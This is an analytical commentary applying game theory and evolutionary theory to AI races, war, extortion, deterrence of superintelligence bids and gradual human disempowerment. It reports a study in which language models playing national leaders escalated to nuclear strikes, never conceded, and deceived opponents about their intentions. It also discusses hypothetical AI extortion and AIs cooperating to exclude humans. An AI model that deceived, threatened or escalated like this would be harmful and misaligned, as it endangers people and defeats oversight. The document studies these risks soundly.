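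### When the more successful strategy spreads

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team works out its best choice, whereas in the evolutionary models of The Anh Han and colleagues, strategies that earn more become more common. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams have to complete a number of development steps. Safe teams pay for precautions at every step, while unsafe teams skip them and move faster. The more often a team skips precautions, the more likely it is to suffer a setback, which hurts only that team.

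A simplified version shows how the danger changes the game. It assumes that precautions cost nothing and that careless teams work twice as fast as careful ones and always finish ahead of them. Two careful teams share each prize, so each earns half a prize per period. Two careless teams finish twice as often, but with probability *r* they lose what they have won, so each earns 1 − *r*. A careless team facing a careful one earns 2(1 − *r*), and the careful team earns nothing.

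If *r* is below one-half, two careless teams do better than two careful ones, so the teams have no collective action problem. Between one-half and three-quarters, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each team does better by being careless whatever the other does, but both do worse than if both were careful. Above three-quarters, a team with a careful rival does better by being careful too, and the game becomes a stag hunt. If a regulator slowed the race when *r* was below one-half, the teams would be worse off. But this calculation leaves out everyone else, and if setbacks also harmed the public, regulation could be worthwhile at a much lower risk.

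*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) also includes the possibility that a careless team is exposed and nobody adopts its product. This loss of customers acts like a fine. It is a market remedy, one of three kinds of remedy that de Neufville and Baum consider, along with government regulation and self-organization by the community. It works only if customers learn of the carelessness before it does serious damage.

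### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The same choice between game models applies to states racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that this race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Because the race is so dangerous, each state would rather hold back if its rival does, and races only if it expects its rival to race. If so, the states would need assurance that their rivals will hold back more than they would need penalties for racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

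The earlier calculation for a single actor shows when a race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a stag hunt. Suppose a state's rival has stopped. If a catastrophe would be as bad as the prize is good, the state gains by racing alone as long as the risk is below one-half. If a catastrophe would be ten times as bad, the risk must be below one in eleven. Below the threshold, the state faces a prisoner's dilemma, and above it, the race is a stag hunt if the state would still race when its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result, since in their model low risk sustains racing and high risk rules it out.

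This argument treats the risk as fixed, whereas in the attrition model and in *Racing to the Precipice* the competitors choose it. A state might believe that with enough care it could reduce the risk of racing alone to 2 percent, which would give it a reason to continue after its rival stopped. Reducing the risk would also be easier then, because the state would have more time for precautions.

Governments may also disagree about the danger. Suppose one puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent and the other at 2 percent, and both think a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning the prize would be good. The first would stop if the other did, but the second would race whether or not the first stopped. If the first government knows this, it will probably race too, so one government that thinks the risk is low can be enough to keep both racing.

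Even governments that agree about the danger might keep racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It also predicts that racing would encourage secrecy and make joint safety research much harder, which would leave rival governments with fewer ways to settle how dangerous the technology is.

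## Why rational agents fight and make threats

An arms race makes both sides poorer and more afraid, but it need not end in war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why war ever happens. War harms both sides, so they would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory or power it would produce. Hendrycks builds the textbook's account of conflict on this puzzle.

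Suppose countries A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting, win or lose. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. These splits are the bargaining range, and its width of 20 equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting. The result requires that the prize can be divided and that neither side likes gambling for its own sake.

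Many familiar explanations of war do not show why states would reject a deal that leaves both sides better off than fighting. The absence of a world government explains only why states are able to fight, and the security dilemma explains only why they fear each other. Expecting to gain from war does not explain it either, because A expects to gain 50 from war here and would still prefer 60 without fighting.

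Hendrycks argues that automated armies would make politicians readier to fight, because fewer of their own citizens would die. If automation cut each side's cost of war from 10 to 2, the range of acceptable deals would shrink to between 58 and 62. A deal would still be possible, but a smaller misjudgement would be enough to prevent it. The danger is greater if leaders take the gains of a war while others suffer the harm. Fearon considers such wars important in practice but leaves them out of his theory, which treats each state as a single actor.

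### Deals that one side could break

In a commitment problem, both sides prefer some deal to war, but at least one would have reason to break it. Hendrycks lists three sources of such problems: power shifts, first-strike advantages and indivisible goods.

A power shift can cause a war. Suppose a prize is worth 100 a year for ten years, and the winner of a war keeps it for all the years that remain. A's chance of winning is 0.6 this year and 0.9 from next year on. If B fights now, it can expect 40 percent of 1,000, less 10 for the war, which is 390. If B waits, it can expect only 80 from a war next year (10 percent of the remaining 900, less 10), so A will need to offer it only 80 in total over those nine years to avoid a war. Even if A gave up the whole prize this year, B would end with only 180, so B fights now.

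A 60–40 split every year would have given A 600 and B 400, whereas war gives them 590 and 390. But A would gain by breaking the agreement next year, and B knows it. Fearon points out that the declining side fights because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

Hendrycks worries that nobody can predict how powerful AI systems will become, and that a country might attack to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The example suggests that the speed of the change matters a lot. If A's chance of winning rose only to 0.65, B could get as much as 405 by waiting, so A could prevent a war by making concessions this year. But a sudden jump in AI capability could shift power so much that the rising side couldn't offer enough to make up for it.

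A first-strike advantage can remove the bargaining range even if power does not change over time. In the earlier example of a single prize of 100, suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first but only 0.45 if B did. A will not keep the peace for less than 65, which is what it can expect from a surprise attack after the costs of war. B will not accept less than 45, which leaves A at most 55, so no split satisfies both. In general, this happens when the gap between the two probabilities, here 0.30, exceeds the combined costs of war as a share of the prize, here 0.20.

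Hendrycks illustrates the problem with a prisoner's dilemma in which attacking is the dominant strategy. Repeating the game does not help as it did in the earlier games, because the victim may not survive to retaliate. Fearon doubts that states often face such an extreme case. He finds no sign that European leaders in July 1914 thought war was inevitable for that reason alone, even though they believed strongly in striking first. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range and make other problems harder to solve.

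According to Hendrycks, AI could create first-strike advantages through cyberattacks on a rival's infrastructure, or through a sudden lead that a country wants to use before it disappears. He recommends keeping defence stronger than attack, for instance by building an off-switch into advanced AIs. An off-switch could discourage an AI from attacking its operators, but it would not reassure a rival state that fears those operators. He also calls the early American debate about a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union a case of first-strike advantage. It fits the power-shift problem better, since the aim was to stop the Soviet Union from getting nuclear weapons. The two problems need different remedies, because protecting weapons from surprise attack does not stop a rival from growing stronger.

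When a good can't be divided, the bargaining range exists but no available outcome falls inside it. If one side must get the whole prize, A's share is either 0 or 100, and neither lies between 50 and 70. Hendrycks imagines an AI training system that would let its owner dominate the world but would lose its power if rivals divided its computers among themselves.

Most such goods are easier to share than they look. A could take the whole prize and pay B something between 30 and 50. The two could also hold a lottery that A wins 60 percent of the time, much as Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. But if B lost the lottery, it would have a reason to fight, because it would have nothing and could still expect 30 from war. Powell (2006) therefore argues that indivisible goods are really a commitment problem. Countries could share the output of Hendrycks's training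 system without dividing the machines, so the harder task would be to stop whoever held the machines from cutting off the others.

### Secrets, bluffs and resentment

Two sides that would keep any agreement may still fail to reach one because they disagree about who would win a war. Suppose they are dividing something worth 100, and war would cost each side 10. If A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and B thinks A has a 40% chance, A will demand at least 70 and B will concede at most 50. War can also start when they agree about the odds but A doesn't know how much war would cost B. Suppose both sides give A a 60% chance of winning, so war is worth 50 to A after costs, and A thinks war is equally likely to cost B 10 or 35. B would concede at most 70 if its cost is 10, and at most 95 if its cost is 35. B would therefore accept a demand for 70 in either case, while a demand for 95 has an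 even chance of leading to war and gives A 72.5 on average. A does better on average by demanding 95 and risking war.

B could try to prevent this by telling A that its own costs are low. But B would say the same if they were high, so A has no reason to believe it. Fearon therefore argues that ignorance alone cannot explain war between rational states, and that they must also have reasons to mislead each other. In 1914, German leaders dismissed Russian warnings as bluster because Russia would have issued them whether or not it intended to fight. A state can make its warnings more believable by mobilizing troops, but mobilization also raises the risk of war.

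States sometimes hide their military advantages because revealing them would help their rivals. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan knew much more about both armies, but revealing how it planned to win would have made winning harder. AI could put states in the same position, since showing a rival a new method of cyberattack would also show it what to defend against.

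Hendrycks instead divides the information problem into misinformation, which is unintended, and disinformation, which is deliberate. His examples of misinformation include language models that state false facts and military AI whose errors look like hostile acts. These could lead to war, but they are accidents, and rivals would often gain by clearing them up. He suggests that summits could help states agree on how dangerous AI is. That is more promising than asking a rival about its military strength, because both sides would gain from an accurate estimate of a shared danger. But a state that is behind might exaggerate the danger to make the leader slow down.

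The theory is better at explaining how wars become possible than at predicting them. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

Hendrycks's last cause, inequality, lies outside bargaining theory. People who feel deprived compared with others may reject a deal that would leave them better off than fighting. In the original example, if B refused any share below 45 as humiliating, A could get only between 50 and 55. If B insisted on more than half, no split would satisfy both. Hendrycks argues that AI could make everyone richer without ending such conflicts, because status and relative power would remain scarce. His evidence is mostly about income and violent crime, so it supports his claim about people better than his suggestion that AIs might fight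 out of social envy.

### Extortion without an explicit threat

Conflict can also leave one side with an unfair share without a fight. The computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012) that one player in an iterated prisoner's dilemma can force a lopsided result on the other. They count points instead of years in jail. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing.

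Hendrycks's example is a strategy called Extort-2. It looks only at the previous round and then cooperates with a fixed probability.

| What happened in the previous round | Chance that Extort-2 cooperates |
|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 8/9 |
| **Extort-2 cooperated, partner defected** | 1/2 |
| **Extort-2 defected, partner cooperated** | 1/3 |
| **Both defected** | 0 |

Over a long game, these probabilities fix a relation between the two players' average scores per round, whatever the partner does:

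extortioner's score − 1 = 2 × (partner's score − 1).

Each player gets 1 point when both defect, and the extortioner, Extort-2, always gains twice as much above that as its partner. If the partner always cooperates, Extort-2 defects in a quarter of the rounds and averages 3.5 points, while the partner averages 2.25. If the partner always defects, both end up with 1. A partner who cares only about its own score will therefore keep cooperating, even though both players would get 3 if they both always cooperated.

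An extortioner can ensure that its payoff is never lower than its partner's. Hendrycks writes that it can ensure a higher payoff in any match, but both players get 1 if the partner always defects. Extortioners also end up with 1 each when they play each other, which is why extortion rarely wins tournaments. When two Extort-2 players meet, each would have to gain twice as much as the other over the mutual-defection payoff of 1. This is possible only if neither gains anything, so they settle into mutual defection. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), an online discussion of the discovery, Dyson describes a tournament in which Extort-2 won many matches but had a low total score, while a generous relative of it won few matches but had a high total score. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated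 Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reports that generous strategies replace extortioners in large evolving populations.

Hendrycks sees these strategies as a warning about AI, especially if a few powerful agents deal with one another repeatedly. He fears threats much worse than occasional defection, such as an AI releasing a slow-acting pathogen and demanding obedience in exchange for the cure, or threatening to make vast numbers of conscious digital minds suffer. AIs that cared impartially about everyone could be the easiest to extort in this way. Some threats would be carried out, because an extortioner that never follows through loses credibility. Hendrycks thinks such extortion may be unlikely but could do immense harm.

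Extort-2 gives this fear only limited support. A player using it makes no demands, and the worst they can do to a partner who defects is defect in return. A kidnapper, by contrast, threatens to leave the victim worse off than if the two had never met. Extort-2 is also most effective against a partner who adapts without considering that the extortioner might change. Press and Dyson note that a partner who does consider this can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores, in the hope of a fairer split. The result also concerns two players, and a single player in a larger group has very limited control over the others, according to *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*.

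Experiments show that people's resistance to extortion depends on the circumstances. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched people with either an extortionate or a generous partner. The extortioners outscored every human opponent but earned less than the generous players, because people withheld cooperation to punish them. But *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. That finding is evidence against relying on human resentment to keep AI extortion in check.

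Unequal power also helps extortioners. In one version of the experiment in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, more powerful players who extorted their partners earned 27.1 cents, while those partners earned 16.1. More powerful players who did not extort earned 22.1 cents. Hendrycks's examples of ransomware and hostage-taking are stronger evidence that threats can benefit those who make them, even when victims understand them perfectly. These examples don't show whether AI agents would choose to make such threats.

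### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave in crises by having them play national leaders. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarizes two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

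Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, ran longer games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two nuclear superpowers and chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew this was an accident.

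The wins in this table leave out the games that models played against themselves.

| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to de-escalate only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that the accident rule turned into all-out war.

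The models also misled each other about their intentions, as bargaining theory would predict. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time, but at higher levels it usually escalated further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, so its opponents came to expect restraint, and some were unprepared when it escalated sharply as a deadline approached. A model that seems cautious in one test may therefore behave quite differently when it faces certain defeat.

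These results are weaker evidence about whether AIs would find a peaceful bargain. Every game had a winner, decided if necessary by comparing the two sides' positions at the end, so the models had little to gain from a settlement that suited both. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour. GPT-5.2 played only four games against rivals without a deadline and eight with one, so its record could also be partly due to chance. Newer models have since replaced all three. Still, GPT-5.2 played 40 turns against itself in one scenario without either side going beyond nuclear signalling, so escalation was not inevitable under these rules.

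### Deterring a bid for superintelligence

Hendrycks applied this kind of reasoning to policy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state close to building superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, so the rivals would sabotage the project first. The rivals could use cyberattacks or, if those failed, physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. If every state expects sabotage, none has much to gain from trying to dominate the others.

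The proposal addresses the power-shift problem. In the ten-year example, B fights because A's chance of winning is about to jump from 0.6 to 0.9. If B could keep that chance from rising above 0.65 by sabotaging A's AI project, a peaceful deal would become possible again. But the sabotage would itself be a preventive attack, and A might respond with war.

Critics object mainly that AI progress is hard to observe. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a state might not recognize a decisive advance in a rival's laboratory until it was too late. It might also attack a project that posed no such threat. The rival would also have reason to hide its progress. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect espionage to reveal a good deal about large projects. To reduce the risk of misunderstanding, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, place data centres far from cities and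 consider AI-assisted inspections.

Deterrence does not require perfect knowledge, since even a moderate chance of losing an expensive project could discourage a state from starting one. But the objection still matters when a state relies on secrecy to protect its project from sabotage. Inspections that reassured its rivals could also show them where to strike. Similarly, Japan could not prove its strength in 1904 without revealing its plans.

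## Natural selection outside biology

Natural selection can change a population whose members make no decisions, such as the trees in the Rockefeller forest. Hendrycks argues that natural selection will also shape AI, and he starts from three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970.

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. Individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and fitness is heritable, so parents who leave many offspring tend to have offspring who do the same. While all three hold, the population will evolve, whether offspring resemble their parents because of genes or because of culture. Resources don't have to be scarce either. If two strains of bacteria have more food than they can use, the one that divides faster will still make up a growing share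 of the total.

Natural selection doesn't require organisms. Lewontin describes experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which an enzyme copied molecules of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, in a test tube. Copying errors produced new variants, including one that resisted a chemical that hinders copying. With the chemical present, the resistant variant doubled every 2 minutes and the original every 4.1. At those rates, starting from equal numbers, the resistant variant would outnumber the original by more than 1,400 to one after 41 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so resistance brought no advantage.

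Hendrycks shortens Lewontin's conditions to variation, retention and differential fitness. Retention means that later versions resemble earlier ones. Fitness is the rate at which people or machines copy, imitate or keep using a variant, and is not a measure of strength or quality. Hendrycks gives the example of sea sponges, which are neither quick nor clever but have survived for hundreds of millions of years.

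He calls these conditions necessary and sufficient, but his version of retention is weaker than Lewontin's principle. Suppose an AI agent spreads because its maker runs a big advertising campaign. Its copies will inherit its traits but not its fitness, since they will spread no faster than other agents once the campaign ends.

### Browsers, firms and tunes

Hendrycks illustrates generalized Darwinism with web browsers. Browsers vary, each release keeps most of the previous one, and some spread faster than others. Early browsers such as Mosaic and Netscape Navigator showed simple, static pages. Chrome offered tabs, video and pop-up blocking, so more people downloaded it and its rivals imitated it. Internet Explorer grew slow and failed to display many websites properly, and Microsoft issued its last version in 2022. Its successor, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

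Engineers designed all these features, but natural selection may still help explain which ones last. *Why We Need a Generalized Darwinism*, by the economists Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), argues that design explains where new variants come from, but not why some last and others disappear. A company can plan every detail of a product without knowing whether customers will keep it.

Their earlier paper, *The Firm as an Interactor* (2004), applies the theory to companies. Habits and routines, such as how a company tests a product, are the things that spread, and the company is an "interactor" whose success or failure in the market determines what happens to its routines. If skipping tests wins a firm customers, it may expand and teach new staff to skip them, and its rivals may copy the practice. People learn routines by watching others, so they also pick up changes the others have made, whereas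 genes don't normally pass on what a parent has learned.

Hodgson and Knudsen argue that Darwinian principles are always necessary to explain how such populations change but "never sufficient on their own". To find out whether careless testing will spread, a researcher would also need to study customers, regulators and how companies learn from one another.

The best-known application of natural selection to culture is the meme, a term Richard Dawkins introduced in 1976 for a unit of culture that replicates, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of making pots. A meme can spread even if it harms the people who carry it. One of Hendrycks's examples is Nazism, which motivated its followers to spread it through propaganda and war, and resulted in the deaths of millions of Germans.

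The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) notes that memetics never became well established among scientists and that the language of selfish memes can mislead. The spread of a theory among physicists can be described either as the success of a meme or as physicists choosing the theory that explains the most. Calling the meme selfish doesn't show that the physicists have lost control of what they believe.

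Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson began a looser and more respected tradition in the 1980s. They define culture as information that affects people's behaviour and that they acquire from others through teaching, imitation and other social learning. This definition does not require anything to copy itself. People can learn from several others at once, make mistakes, and favour whatever the majority or prestigious people do. Researchers in this tradition model these habits mathematically and test them in experiments.

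### Selection and correction in the Price equation

The geneticist George Price published a formula in the 1970s that shows how a population's average trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(ω, z) + E_w(Δz).

Here *z* is the trait and Δz̄ is the change in its average. The selection term, Cov(ω, z), is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, ω. An individual's relative fitness is its number of offspring divided by the population's average. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The transmission term, E_w(Δz), is the average difference in the trait between parents and their offspring, with more weight on parents who have more offspring. If tall people had more children than short people, selection would push average height up. But the average could still fall if children tended to be shorter than their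 parents.

In a hypothetical population of 100 AI agents, half cut corners. Developers replace each corner-cutting agent with an average of 1.2 copies and each careful agent with one. They then correct a tenth of the corner-cutting copies, making them careful.

| | Corner-cutting | Careful | Share that cut corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| **After copying** | 60 | 50 | 54.5% |
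| **After correction** | 54 | 56 | 49.1% |

The selection term adds about 4.5 percentage points. The transmission term subtracts about 5.5, because corner-cutters make up 54.5 percent of the copies and a tenth of those corner-cutters lose the trait. Corner-cutting therefore becomes slightly less common despite being the fitter trait. Variation, retention and differential fitness are all present with or without the correction, so meeting these three conditions does not determine which trait spreads.

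By the same calculation, if developers corrected a tenth of the corner-cutting copies in every generation, the share of those copies would settle at 40 percent. To eliminate the trait, developers would have to correct at least a sixth of them in every generation. Transmission can also increase the share. If developers corrected nothing and a tenth of the careful copies learned to cut corners from their users, the share would rise to 59.1 percent in one generation.

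Hendrycks writes that the equation lets us predict how common a trait will be in later generations, but this requires knowing the copying rates and the changes in transmission for each generation. The 40 percent figure depends on both staying the same, which is a strong assumption about an industry that changes every few months.

Natural selection also does not always make a population fitter. The statistician Ronald Fisher proved in 1930 that average fitness cannot fall if copies never differ from their originals. In the example without correction, the average copying rate rises from 1.1 to 1.109, but with correction it falls to 1.098. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) describes a related effect called survival of the flattest, in which a variant that reproduces quickly can lose to a slower one if the faster variant's offspring often turn out worse.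 Experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect.

Harris expects the difference between parent and offspring to matter even more when AI systems design their successors, because a single redesign can change far more than a mutation does. In his model, fitness could decline towards zero. Fitness is certain to approach the highest level the AIs can reach only under further assumptions, including that fitness has an upper limit and that every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants like itself. This last assumption requires a much stronger form of retention than a resemblance between one version and the next.

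### Whether people copy ideas or rebuild them

Lewontin himself opposed extending the theory to culture. In 1999, he and Joseph Fracchia argued that culture has no equivalent of biological reproduction or natural selection, and that evolutionary accounts leave out power and the particular history of each society. If an empire forces its language on a conquered people, for example, that language will have high cultural fitness, but its number of speakers does not explain the conquest. W. G. Runciman replied in *Culture does evolve* that evolutionary theory can combine general principles with particular histories, as it does for species, but Fracchia and Lewontin were not persuaded.

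In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), the anthropologist Dan Sperber argued against memes on the grounds that one idea can give rise to a very similar one without anybody copying it. Suppose a guest eats a slice of sponge cake and bakes a similar cake at home. The guest may have worked out the recipe from the taste, or may have remembered a recipe they already knew. Sperber thinks people mostly rebuild ideas from what they already know and prefer, which pulls different versions towards the same few forms. In the terms of the Price equation, transmission may then explain more of the change than selection does.

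Cultural evolutionists reply that a population can preserve a practice even if its members learn badly. Joseph Henrich and Boyd showed this in a 1998 model of people who tend to follow the majority. In a simple version of the model, 80 percent of a village bakes bread one way, the rest bake it another way, and learners mistake one method for the other a fifth of the time. If each learner watches one random baker, the share using the common method falls to 68 percent in the next generation. If each learner watches five bakers and adopts what most of them seem to do, it stays at about 81 percent.

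The two schools are now closer than this dispute suggests. Scott-Phillips reports that both accept that people rebuild ideas, but Sperber's school considers this essential to explaining culture, while most other cultural evolutionists leave it out of their models. The objection is also weaker for software, which computers can copy exactly, than for the methods and styles that developers imitate.

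A more practical difficulty is that hardly anyone measures cultural fitness. Daniel Nettle writes in *Hanging On To The Edges* (2017) that these ideas have been around for about forty years, yet journals of sociology, politics and history are not full of cultural fitness calculations. Without them, a researcher can easily call a practice fit because it spread and then say it spread because it was fit. The worked example avoids this circularity only because it starts with known copying rates.

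### More and less Darwinian populations

In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007) reviewed the standard summaries of the theory, including Lewontin's, and proposed two new ones. In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, he treated being Darwinian as a matter of degree and compared populations along several dimensions. They range from paradigm cases, in which natural selection can build something as complex as an eye through many small improvements, to marginal cases, which only roughly fit even the minimal conditions.

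| | Paradigm populations | Marginal populations |
|---|---|---|
| **Inheritance** | Offspring closely resemble their parents | Resemblance is weak or unreliable |
| **Variation** | Plentiful | Scarce |
| **Why some do better** | Mainly their own characteristics | Mainly luck or location |
| **Effect of a small change** | Usually a small change in fitness | Often a large, erratic change in fitness |

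Browsers differ somewhat from typical cases of natural selection because only a few compete at any time and engineers can replace most of a program at once. Part of Internet Explorer's early success also came from factors outside the program, since Microsoft stopped users from removing it and required it for certain websites. Selection still influenced which browsers survived, but engineers designed most of their complexity.

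A population can therefore meet Lewontin's conditions without evolving the way animals have. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's scale to make this point in *The Selfish Machine*, their reply to Hendrycks.

### Losing influence without selfish AI

Hendrycks takes from cultural evolution the idea that things can spread quickly by imitation and harm the people who spread them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) draw on Boyd and Richerson to explain what limits this harm. Cultural practices have until now needed human hosts, so a practice that badly damaged its community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others.

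AI could remove this protection. If AI systems produced and passed on much of a culture, a harmful ideology could keep spreading even as the people who held it suffered or died out. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early sign of this in Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its conversations, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

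Kulveit and colleagues make the same argument about the economy and the state. Companies need workers and customers, and about 60 percent of US national income has gone to labour for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence gives people influence beyond what they have as voters and consumers. If AI could do the work more cheaply, competition would push companies to automate, as in Hendrycks's autonomous economy. Governments that taxed AI profits instead of wages would then have less reason to listen to their citizens.

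This could happen without selfish AI, even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. The competitors are companies, states and cultural practices, and a way of operating that needs fewer people spreads among them. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but have less and less say in how society develops. In the worse one, they can no longer afford necessities such as land and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them.

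In the worked example, voters, consumers and regulators provide the correction. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this correction will weaken as automation spreads, because companies that profit from automation can spend their growing wealth on influencing policy and public opinion. A society that can keep the practice in check at first might therefore lose that ability later.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that this account leaves out organized opposition. All the feedback loops it describes make the problem worse, whereas people have often resisted new technologies or changed how they were used. People also act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can start a run that makes it fail, and fear of losing control to AI could likewise provoke a large political conflict before AI systems could take over much.

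Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice the danger and stop it, and answer that pressure in one area spreads to others. A government trying to protect jobs, for example, would face lobbying from the companies cutting them. This is a reason to think resistance could fail, but not evidence that it would. Jedlička aims to widen the range of plausible futures, not to show that resistance would succeed. If people's influence depends on being needed, opposition has its best chance early, while companies and governments still rely on the people who object.

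## How cooperation evolves, and when it may exclude humans

Natural selection can also produce cooperation. Genes work together in genomes, cells in bodies, and people in companies and states. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) describes five mechanisms that allow cooperation to spread and gives a simple condition for each. In the textbook, Hendrycks uses four of these mechanisms to ask how AIs might come to cooperate. He thinks AIs could learn to cooperate with one another and leave people out.

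In Nowak's models, a cooperator bears a cost, *c*, to give someone else a larger benefit, *b*. A defector bears no cost and gives no benefit. Nowak measures cost and benefit in fitness, so help counts only if it leads the recipient to reproduce more, genetically or culturally.

Without a special mechanism, defectors outcompete cooperators. Suppose eleven agents all interact with one another, *b* is 5, *c* is 1, and six of the agents cooperate. Each cooperator gets help from five of its ten partners and averages 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. Each defector gets help from six of its ten partners and averages 3. Defectors therefore spread until no cooperators remain, and the average payoff falls from about 2.2 to zero. If everyone had cooperated, it would have been 4. Fisher's theorem about rising average fitness doesn't apply here, because an agent's fitness depends on how many others cooperate.

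### The five rules

The table gives Nowak's condition for each mechanism, and what it requires when *b* is 5 and *c* is 1.

| Mechanism | What the symbols mean | Condition | With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct reciprocity** | *w*: chance that the same two individuals meet again | *w* > *c*/*b* | *w* above 0.2 |
| **Indirect reciprocity** | *q*: chance of knowing another's reputation | *q* > *c*/*b* | *q* above 0.2 |
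| **Kin selection** | *r*: relatedness, the chance of sharing a gene | *r* > *c*/*b* | *r* above 0.2 |
| **Network reciprocity** | *k*: average number of neighbours | *b*/*c* > *k* | Fewer than 5 neighbours |
| **Group selection** | *n*: maximum group size; *m*: number of groups | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m* | *n* less than 4 times *m* |

Nowak derives the rule for direct reciprocity by comparing tit-for-tat, the strategy that won Axelrod's tournaments, with always defecting. Each entry in the payoff matrix is the row player's total payoff.

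| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) | −*c* |
| **Always defect** | *b* | 0 |

Two tit-for-tat players each gain *b* − *c* in every round, and the game lasts 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average. A defector gains *b* from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing afterwards. If *w* is 0.5, the average is two rounds, so tit-for-tat players each earn 8 from each other and a defector earns 5 from a tit-for-tat player. If *w* is 0.1, tit-for-tat players each earn about 4.4 and a defector still earns 5. The two payoffs are equal when *w* is 0.2.

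When *w* is above 0.2, a population of tit-for-tat players can keep defectors out, but cooperation may still fail to get started, because always defecting is also stable. In an evenly mixed population, tit-for-tat does better than always defecting only if *w* is above one-third. In a large population under weak selection, *w* must be above three-sevenths for a single tit-for-tat player to have a better chance of taking over than it would by luck alone.

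One accidental defection can also set off a long series of retaliations between two tit-for-tat players. A more generous version of the strategy forgives a defection with probability 1 − *c*/*b*, which is 80 percent in this example. Whether cooperation prevails also depends on how strategies spread. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) describes simple evolutionary processes that reach the highest payoff in all the dilemmas it covers, but notes that cooperation is never fully stable.

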